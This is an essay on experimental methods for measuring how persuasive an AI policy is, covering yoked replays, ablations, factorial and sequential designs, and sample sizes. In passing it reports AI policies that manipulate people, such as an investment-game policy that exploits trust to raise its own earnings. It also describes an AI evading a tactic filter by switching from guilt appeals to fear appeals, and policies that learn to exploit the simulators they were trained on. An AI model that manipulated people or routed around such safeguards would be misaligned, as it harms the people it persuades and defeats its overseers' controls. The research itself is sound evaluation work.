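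Suppose the live policy moves people by 10 percentage points, the script by 6 and the transcript by 5 (all invented). The live and script groups both write replies, but only the live group gets answers to them, so the difference of 4 points estimates the effect of responsiveness. Each person in the script group should get the messages from a different live conversation, so both groups receive the same content on average. The script and transcript groups both get messages that aren't fitted to them, but only the script group writes replies, so the difference of 1 point estimates the effect of taking part. An experiment with only the live policy and the transcript would show a gap of 5 points but couldn't separate these two effects.

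Both estimates could be biased. An AI that ignores a direct answer may annoy people, so some of the 4 points could be harm from a bad script. Transcript readers also see the other person's replies, which make the AI's messages easier to follow and may hide part of the benefit of taking part. One remedy is to give some readers a transcript from a person who raised the same objection as they did, and give others a randomly chosen transcript. Comparing the two groups would estimate the value of a fitting answer without anyone having to chat.

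Yoking can also match content and time, which the earlier comparisons between conversations and static messages rarely did. A yoked transcript contains exactly the claims the partner read, and a program can reveal them at the original pace.

### What yoking gets wrong

*Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of adaptive help in an educational game, explains why yoking appeals to researchers. Both partners receive the same help, so a difference in outcome may come from fitting the help to the learner rather than from the help itself. The paper also warns that the second partner may receive suitable help by chance, if their needs match the first partner's.

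A yoked comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of adapting. The yoked partner gets a message chosen for somebody else, much like the mismatched readers in studies of targeting, and sending everyone the same good message may work better. Suppose 90% of people move 10 points after facts and −2 after a story, while the other 10% react the opposite way. An AI that always recognises the type moves everyone by 10 points. Yoked partners get the right message 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and move 7.84 points on average, so the yoked difference is 2.16 points. But sending everyone the facts would move people 8.8 points on average, so adapting adds only 1.2 points over the best single message.

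The psychologist Russell Church described a less obvious flaw in 1964. Random differences between individuals can produce a systematic difference between the groups, because only one partner influences what both receive.

A live group can move further than its yoked partners even if the AI ignores what people write. Suppose the AI recites claims until each user leaves. Half of the users are interested, stay for 12 claims and move 1 point per claim. The other half stay for 4 claims and move 0.25 points per claim. The average effect is (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 points. Their yoked partners read 8 claims on average and move 0.625 points per claim on average. The number of claims a partner reads is unrelated to how far each claim moves them, so the partners' average effect is 8 × 0.625 = 5 points, which is 1.5 points less than the live group's.

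In general, if each of n claims moves a person by s points, this bias equals the covariance of s and n, which measures how much people who hear more claims also tend to be easier to persuade. The bias is negative if resistant people argue more and so draw out more claims, in which case yoking could hide a benefit of responsiveness.

Randomly choosing who talks doesn't remove the bias. Researchers could remove most of it by giving every conversation the same number of turns and messages of similar length, so that interested people can't get more material from the AI. Pairing people by interest as well as by initial attitude would also help. Without these steps, a difference between yoked partners is weak evidence that the AI chose its messages well.

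### Policies trained on models of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained policies against models of people and then ran them on real people. The policies controlled rewards and pictures rather than arguments, but a persuasion researcher would follow the same procedure.

In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, hoping for a reward. The policy placed the rewards to make people prefer one square, but it had to assign exactly 25 to each. The researchers fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people from an earlier study, trained the policy against that network, and tested it on 157 new people. The network tracked each new person's choices so that the policy could adapt to that person.

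People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated players. No preference would be 50%, so the effect on people was about three-quarters as large as the effect in simulation. Both squares had the same number of rewards, so the effect came entirely from timing. The policy placed rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square.

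In the second experiment, people had to press a key for a common shape and not press it for a rare one. The policy ordered the shapes without using the individual's responses, so it was a trained version of a fixed script. People made an average of 11.7 errors with its ordering and 9.5 with a random one.

The third experiment was a ten-round investment game in which the policy chose how much of each person's investment to repay. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first and then cut the repayments sharply. It earned more from people than random repayments did, though slightly less than in simulation. Testing only the generous opening would have shown its cost but not the later profit.

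A much simpler policy later did about as well in the task with the squares. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) wrote a rule by hand for a competition with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. As long as a person kept choosing the target, rewards arrived in a regular pattern with slowly widening gaps. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target.

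Across 262 people, the rule produced a preference of 69.8%, close to the trained policy's 70% in a separate experiment. It also beat the best fixed schedule by about 5 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responsiveness, because another team designed that schedule and may have had different ideas about what attracts people.

The competition's organisers reached a different conclusion about design in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025). They reported that schedules based on mathematical models of choice worked better than those based on psychological principles, whereas the hand-written rule came from the psychological idea that people like regularity. The two conclusions may concern different parts of the competition, since the organisers had previously described the fixed schedules separately.

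### Does a distilled rule work as well?

The hand-written rule did not imitate a trained policy, so it is only indirect evidence about distillation. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested the whole sequence, from a policy trained on simulated players to a simple rule that imitates it.

Groups of four people shared a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, a policy divided resources among the players, who could keep their share or return some of it to the pool, where it grew by 40%. If everyone kept everything, the pool ran out. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played earlier games, then trained a policy to maximise the total that these simulated players kept over the whole game.

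With real players, the trained policy produced a total about 150% higher than the best of three simple rules. That rule divided the pool in proportion to what each player had last returned. Under it, 60% of games lasted to the final round, but none of them ended with all four players still receiving something. Under the trained policy, 65% of games lasted to the final round, and all four players were still receiving something in more than half of those.

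When the researchers examined the policy, they found that it shared more equally when the pool was fuller. It also cut off players who gave nothing back, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then tempted them back with a generous offer. They turned the first of these observations into a formula. If the pool holds R units and player i returned cᵢ in the last round, the player's share is

eᵢ = w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · cᵢ/Σc, with w = (R/200)²².

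The weight w determines how equal the shares are. At 180 units, w is only about 0.1, so the players who returned the most still get most of the resources. At 198 units, w is 0.8 and the shares are nearly equal. The researchers found the exponent of 22 by trying many values on the simulated players. Sharing equally too early left returning players with too little to take part properly. A label such as "shares equally when resources are plentiful" would have left out how plentiful they must be, which is what made the rule work.

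In the next experiment, the distilled rule and the trained policy both beat the proportional rule, and their totals did not differ significantly. The distilled rule also produced less inequality. In a later experiment with twice as many groups, a retrained policy achieved a somewhat higher total than the rule, but players found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play with it again.

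This is good evidence that a short rule can keep most of a policy's effect, at least when the rule still responds to people. But in the first of these comparisons, Koster and colleagues explained the simple rules to the players, so some of the distilled rule's success may have come from the explanation rather than the formula.

A persuasive conversation would be harder to distil into a simple rule than the game. The game's rule uses five numbers each round, but a rule for talking to Marta has to account for how "I drive in for night shifts" changes which fact will help. If researchers use a language model to interpret such remarks, the supposedly simple rule may still contain much of the original policy. They would have to check how much the rule depends on the model's judgement, for instance by having the model choose from prewritten answers.

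### What does a failed replay mean?

The networks in both projects learned from people doing the same task. Developers of persuasive AI often instead simulate people by instructing a language model to play a person, which is riskier. A policy that persuades simulated people but fails on real ones may have learned to exploit the simulation.

In an example conversation from Zeng and colleagues, a simulated donor starts to talk like the fundraiser. The AI asks how much the donor would like to give to a children's charity, and the donor answers, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" The dialogue's labels treat this reply as an offer of a donation. One exchange doesn't show how common such errors are. But the researchers used simulated conversations both to train the policy and to evaluate it, so their evaluation would be poor at detecting them.

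Moore and colleagues measured how closely simulated targets resemble people. A language model rated conversations and the accompanying changes in belief for human-likeness, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0, and an ordinary language model playing a person scored 64.7. Describing the person's network of related beliefs in the model's instructions didn't help (64.2). A third simulator scored 81.3 by splitting each persuasive message into separate claims and calculating how each claim changes the related beliefs before writing a reply. Ratings from a language model are weaker evidence than a comparison with the belief changes of particular people would be.

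Persuaders' results also depended on the simulator. A naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated target 7.6 points in the intended direction on a 100-point scale, but moved the more structured one 6.9 points the other way. The ranking of leading AI models as persuaders changed too. A developer who trained a policy against the ordinary target could therefore reward messages that wouldn't work on a more realistic one.

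The AI in the DeepMind experiments also used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones. A list of tactics from simulated conversations may therefore describe exchanges that real people would seldom have, even if the policy hasn't changed.

A policy trained against the wrong kind of learner can lose much of its effect. Dezfouli and colleagues took a policy trained to steer a standard learning algorithm and ran it on their model of human choices. The preference for the target was 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the policy trained on that model. Measured from the 50% baseline, the effect was less than a third as large. They also warn of *extrapolation error*: a policy may push people into situations absent from the data used to build the model, where its predictions are little more than guesses.

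A replay could also fail for a simpler reason, such as a topic on which people rarely change their minds. Adding an untrained version of the same AI to the experiment would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the trained policy moves simulated people by 12 points but real people by only 3. If the untrained AI moves real people by 8, the policy probably learned something in training that works only in simulation. If the untrained AI also moves them by 3, the topic or the audience is a more likely explanation. In either case, some of the policy's tactics may still be useful, because a good argument can lose its effect when used at the wrong moment.

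A null result from a component test is hard to interpret unless the whole policy has also been tested on real people. If a researcher extracts tactics from a policy trained on simulated people, tests them as fixed messages on real people, and finds no effect, taking the policy apart might have destroyed its persuasive power. But the whole policy might have had no effect on those people either.

When a policy fails in replay, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining the model of people on the new data and repeating the process until a policy works. Koster and colleagues did much the same after a success, adding data from 453 groups before training their second policy. That policy beat the distilled rule, which the first had only matched, although the final experiment was also larger and so better able to detect a small lead.

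### The limits of replay

Even a successful live replay estimates only one policy's average effect, for the topics and people in the experiment. It also requires access to the original policy. If a company withdraws or changes a model, outside researchers may be unable to run the same policy again, and the same instructions can produce different behaviour in its successor. Researchers can guard against this by using models whose weights they can store, and by saving the instructions, settings and conversations. Saved conversations allow yoked and scripted replays after the model becomes unavailable, but they can't show how the AI would have answered a person who raised a new objection.

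Exposing people to a policy optimised to manipulate them needs more care than showing them a leaflet. Akbulut and colleagues had an ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversee their experiments. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check that they understood it. In a yoked replay, researchers can also remove dangerous conversations before anyone else reads them. But the replay shows one participant's words to another, so Marta would have to agree to share her conversation, and the researchers would have to remove details that identified her or her sister.

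Low stakes protect participants, but a replay with low stakes can't show how people would respond to higher ones. In the competition to steer choices, participants who didn't develop a strong preference under the winning rule collected about 28 rewards, while those who did collected 24.6. At one cent per reward, being steered cost the second group about three cents. People might be more careful when their savings or health are at stake, or they might be frightened and easier to manipulate.

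## When is a component test better than a replay, and when are both needed?

Replay is better for judging how persuasive one particular system is, as a developer might need to do when deciding whether to release it. It measures the effect of the whole policy, including how the policy combines, orders and adapts its tactics, so there is no need to assume that the tactics' separate effects sum to the total.

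A user could give the same model more persuasive instructions, though, so testers should replay the most persuasive version they can find. Component tests of different instructions help them find it.

A replay measures only the total effect, so it can't explain how the policy persuades. Ablations, which ban a tactic, come closer to explaining this, but the AI may make up for the banned tactic with others. This is a serious concern when an ablation changes little, but less so when it removes most of the effect, because other tactics evidently didn't make up for the loss.

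A test of a safeguard should also measure whether the AI compensates for a blocked tactic by using another. A filter that blocks guilt appeals is useless if the AI switches to fear appeals and persuades just as well. Component tests can suggest which tactics to block, but only a replay with the filter on can show whether blocking them makes the AI less persuasive.

The best case for component tests is prediction, since nobody can replay a policy that doesn't exist yet. Psychotherapy researchers already use *component network meta-analysis* to estimate what each part of a treatment contributes, by pooling evidence from many treatments that contain different parts. But *Dismantling Psychological Interventions for Youth with Complex Trauma* has to assume that the contributions add up, and it records whether a part was present but not how intense it was or when it came. *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour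 therapy for panic disorder* looked for interactions between parts and found none, but warns that its data were too sparse to rule them out.

The same instruction to focus on information seemed to make some AI models more persuasive but made GPT-5 less persuasive, so predictions from component tests need checking. Researchers could publish a prediction of how persuasive a new system will be, then replay that system with people. The size of the error would show how well findings about tactics carry over to that system.

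### How many people does each test need?

The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the necessary formulas in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If an experiment splits N people equally between two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ with the usual 5% two-sided test, δ must be 2.8 standard errors. The required number of people is therefore

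N = (2 × 2.8 × σ/δ)².

Suppose people's final ratings still vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their initial ratings. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes (5.6 × 20/3)², or about 1,400 people.

Estimating an interaction between two ingredients requires four groups: neither ingredient, each one alone, and both. The standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of a two-group comparison, so detecting an interaction as large as the two-group difference takes four times as many people. Detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

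| Effect to detect | Size | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two groups | 10 pp | 125 |
| Difference between two groups | 3 pp | 1,400 |
| Interaction in a two-by-two experiment | 3 pp | 5,600 |
| Interaction in a two-by-two experiment | 1.5 pp | 22,300 |

A whole-policy replay can therefore use a small sample if the policy is very persuasive, while a study of how its tactics combine may need well over a hundred times as many people. The petition experiments collected 17,950 responses, so samples that large are expensive but feasible.

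Running the smaller experiment anyway risks missing the interaction or overestimating it. With 1,400 people, an interaction of 1.5 points has only a 10% chance of reaching significance. Significant estimates will average about 5 points, more than three times the true value.

The same arithmetic applies to measuring how much of a live tactic's effect is lost when it is turned into a static message. Suppose 1,400 people were enough to detect a tactic's effect of 3 points in live conversation. If the static version has no effect at all, showing that the two versions differ takes 5,600 people. If the static version keeps 30% of the effect, showing the difference takes about 11,000. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, gives the same rule for detecting a 70% reduction, which takes four times as many people per group as detecting the original effect, in twice as many groups.

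### Testing many ingredients at once

Factorial experiments use participants efficiently because everyone contributes to the estimate of every main effect. In *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, Watkins and Newbold (2020) compare designs for testing seven parts of an online therapy for depression. Their factorial trial needed 736 people. Seven separate experiments would have needed 5,152, and a study that removed the parts one after another would have needed 2,576.

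However, a full factorial with seven ingredients has 128 versions. Watkins and Newbold reduced this to 32 by using a *fractional factorial*, a carefully chosen subset. The drawback is *aliasing*, which means that some effects cannot be separated from each other.

The earlier worked example shows how this happens. A policy with a diagnostic question, facts and a story moved people by 10 points, and 6 of those points required all three. Suppose an experimenter runs only four of the eight possible versions: question alone (0 points), facts alone (4), story alone (4) and all three (10). The versions with facts average 7 points and those without average 2, so facts seem to add 5 points. If the experimenter ran the other four versions instead, facts would seem to add only 2. Across all eight versions, the main effect of facts is 3.5 points.

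Each half of the experiment mixes the effect of facts with the interaction between question and story, and neither can measure the interaction among all three. *Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, calls a design that mixes main effects with two-way interactions *resolution 3*. Watkins and Newbold's trial had resolution 4, so its main effects were mixed only with interactions among three or more parts.

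Researchers usually justify this by assuming such interactions are small. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial that uses 16 of 32 possible versions, so it can't separate each main effect from a four-way interaction. The trial's planners accept this because their theory predicts no sizeable interactions among three or four parts.

Theory predicts this kind of interaction for a policy that asks a question and then chooses between facts and a story. A fractional factorial is therefore good for screening a long list of tactics but poor for finding out whether responsiveness matters. Persuasion researchers also have less need to limit the number of versions they test, because a new version of a chatbot may require only another paragraph of instructions. Checking that the model follows those instructions is harder than writing them.

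### Randomising during the conversation

A factorial experiment assigns all the ingredients at the start. A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, or SMART, assigns people again at later stages. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022), describes an invented trial with 400 smokers. Half start with a mindfulness app and half with the app plus daily prompts. After two weeks, the 200 who have recently smoked are randomly assigned to two levels of online advice. The comparison of starting treatments uses all 400 people, but the comparison of advice levels uses only those 200.

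A persuasion experiment could fit this into one chat. The AI would open with facts or a story, chosen at random, and people would rate their attitude. The program would then choose at random again for the second stage, and people would give a final rating. Among people who received both texts, comparing the final ratings of those who got the facts first with those who got the story first would estimate the effect of order.

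The experiment could also estimate the value of responding to people. To do this, the researchers would report the second-stage results separately for each kind of reply, then apply the earlier formula for rebuilding a policy from separate tests.

SMARTs need large samples because their comparisons often include only some of the participants. Suppose an experimenter wants to compare two second messages among people whom the opening left unmoved. Detecting a 3-point difference requires 1,400 such people, so if half of all participants are unmoved, the experiment must start with 2,800. Finding out whether the better second message depends on the opening would require 11,200.

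A *micro-randomised trial* randomises much more often and measures the outcome soon after each random choice. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, every day for 60 days, a program randomly chose a type of text message (or none) and a time of day for each participant, then asked them to rate their mood three hours later. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) used the design with 25 psychotherapy students who practised on simulated patients for five weeks. The study shows that the method can be used with language models, but it did not test persuasion.

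In a persuasive chat, the program could randomly assign the AI at each turn either to answer the person's latest objection or to make an unrelated argument. People would rate their support after every message, as in Moore and colleagues' experiment, which allowed up to ten messages from each side. If ratings typically change by 8 points between messages, detecting a 1-point benefit from answering the objection would take about 2,000 turns. Four hundred people with five such turns each would be enough if the changes are roughly independent.

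This is the most direct test of responsiveness, but immediate ratings miss later benefits, such as those from asking a diagnostic question. Nahum-Shani and colleagues recommend micro-randomised trials for short-term effects and sequential multiple assignment randomised trials (SMARTs) for longer-term ones. A ten-minute chat can have both kinds of effect, so researchers should also analyse the final rating.

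The psychologist Linda Collins developed the *multiphase optimisation strategy* (MOST), a framework that can include these designs. Researchers first choose the parts, then usually run a factorial experiment to find the best combination. Although the method is built around components, its last step is to test the whole package against an existing treatment. Watkins and Newbold cite a treatment for smoking, built this way, that outperformed recommended care.

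MOST can't measure the effects of order or responsiveness unless one of its experiments varies them. Watkins and Newbold balanced the order of the modules so that each module came early equally often, and left the effect of order for a later experiment.

### What happened when therapists removed parts?

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about whether the named parts of a treatment explain its success. A *dismantling study* compares a full treatment with a version that lacks one or more parts, much like an ablation. An *additive study* adds a part to an existing treatment. A dismantling study from 1996 compared three groups of about 50 patients with depression. One group received full cognitive behavioural therapy, another received it without work on their deepest beliefs, and the third only planned and carried out more activities. The three groups improved about equally.

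*Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) combined 27 comparisons of both types. The fuller treatments did 0.20 standard deviations worse on average, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.15. Ahn and Wampold concluded that specific ingredients were not responsible for the benefits of therapy. That would leave factors common to all therapies, such as the relationship with the therapist, as the explanation.

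*Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013) covered more than three times as many studies and analyzed dismantling and additive studies separately. Across 30 dismantling studies, the full treatment was better than the reduced one by only 0.01 standard deviations (interval −0.11 to 0.12). In the additive studies, the extra part improved the problem under treatment by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.24).

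The trials may have been too small. Therapy beats a placebo by about 0.48 standard deviations. Bell and colleagues calculate that detecting a part worth half of that would take over 250 patients per group, but the average group had 23. Groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.84 or more, which is larger than the effect of the whole treatment, so a null result from one such trial is almost no evidence that the part has no effect.

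The pooled result is harder to dismiss, because its interval excludes an average loss of 0.24. But it is an average, so a few parts could still be important even if many are not. Bell and colleagues found little sign that the parts differed in this way, though small trials are poor at detecting such differences.

The researchers' expectations may also explain why additive studies did better. They usually add a part because they believe in it, and often remove one because they suspect it is unnecessary. In *The sleeper effect*, Flückiger, Del Re and Wampold (2015) tested directly whether the benefit of an added part grows by the follow-up and found no significant increase, although it had seemed to grow to 0.28.

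Larger trials have not settled the matter. *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023) tested seven parts of the therapy on 767 people, who improved by an average of 7.8 points on a 27-point depression scale. Six of the parts had no detectable effect. The seventh, training people to become absorbed in activities, improved scores by 0.54 points after six months but had no benefit at the end of treatment. Because the trial tested each part at two times with a lenient 10% significance threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such findings. The trial also had no untreated group, so nobody knows how much of the 7.8-point improvement came from the therapy.

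A trial of 3,936 Japanese adults offers another explanation for the null results. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) compared single skills and pairs of skills with a waiting list. Learning to solve problems reduced depression by 0.52 standard deviations, planning activities reduced it by 0.65, and the two together reduced it by 0.67. Removing problem-solving from the pair would therefore reduce the benefit by only about 0.02, so a dismantling study could easily have missed that problem-solving works well by itself.

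Part of that overlap comes from the choice of control group. Using any version of the app may help, perhaps because people expect to improve, and adding the effects of two skills counts that benefit twice. Measured against people who used the app only to record their symptoms, the effect was 0.16 for problem-solving and 0.31 for the two skills together. By subtraction, the effect of planning activities was about 0.29, so the overlap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.14.

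The same problem can arise in persuasion experiments, which is another reason to give the control group a neutral chat. If removing a tactic doesn't reduce persuasion, the experimenter still has to test the tactic alone before concluding that it doesn't persuade people.

### One experiment with both methods

A combined experiment can measure both the effect of the whole policy and the share of that effect that remains when the policy is broken into separate tactics, using the same people and topics. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) used a related design with 543 people in five groups, ranging from a chatbot with two fixed questions to a fully interactive one that combined guidance, suggestions and feedback. Each group had only about 109 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.38 standard deviations.

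For persuasion, suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 6,000 people to six groups of 1,000. All the results below are invented.

| Group | What people meet | Final rating | Effect in pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A neutral chat with the AI | 52 | – |
| Live policy | The full persuasive conversation | 62 | 10 |
| Yoked replay | The transcript of someone else's live conversation | 57 | 5 |
| Strong static message | One fixed text that combines the extracted tactics | 59 | 7 |
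| Ablation: no facts | The live policy without factual claims | 55 | 3 |
| Ablation: no questions | The live policy without diagnostic questions | 60 | 8 |

The share of the effect that the components recover is

(static message − control) ÷ (live policy − control) = (59 − 52) ÷ (62 − 52) = 70%.

With a standard deviation of 20, the 95% interval around the 70% runs from about 54% to 86%. Halving its width would take 24,000 people.

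The static message has to be strong, or the 70% will reflect bad writing instead of the limits of decomposition. The researchers could pilot a dozen texts and keep the best. They would then have to measure that text's effect again in new people, as this experiment does, because the top score in a pilot is usually due partly to luck.

The yoked transcript recovers only 50% of the effect, perhaps because the AI chose its words for someone else. Separating responsiveness from the benefit of taking part would require another group that gets a fixed script.

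In the ablations, the effect falls by 7 points without facts and by 2 without questions. As in the earlier worked example, these losses can't be added, because the questions may work by helping the AI choose its facts. A seventh group without either ingredient would test this. If its effect is 3 points, the same as in the group without facts, then questions add 2 points when the AI has facts and nothing when it doesn't. However, detecting that 2-point interaction reliably would take about 12,500 people across the four groups involved.

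A team that can't run the whole experiment at once could run it in stages. MOST tests the whole package last because it is a method for building new ones, but a study of an existing policy should test the whole policy first. About 1,400 people, divided between the live policy and the control, would be enough to detect an effect of 3 points or more. If no effect appears, there is little point in recruiting thousands more participants to test the policy's parts. If the effect is large, the team should test the strong static message next, since its result determines how much of the effect is left for order, tailoring and responsiveness to explain.
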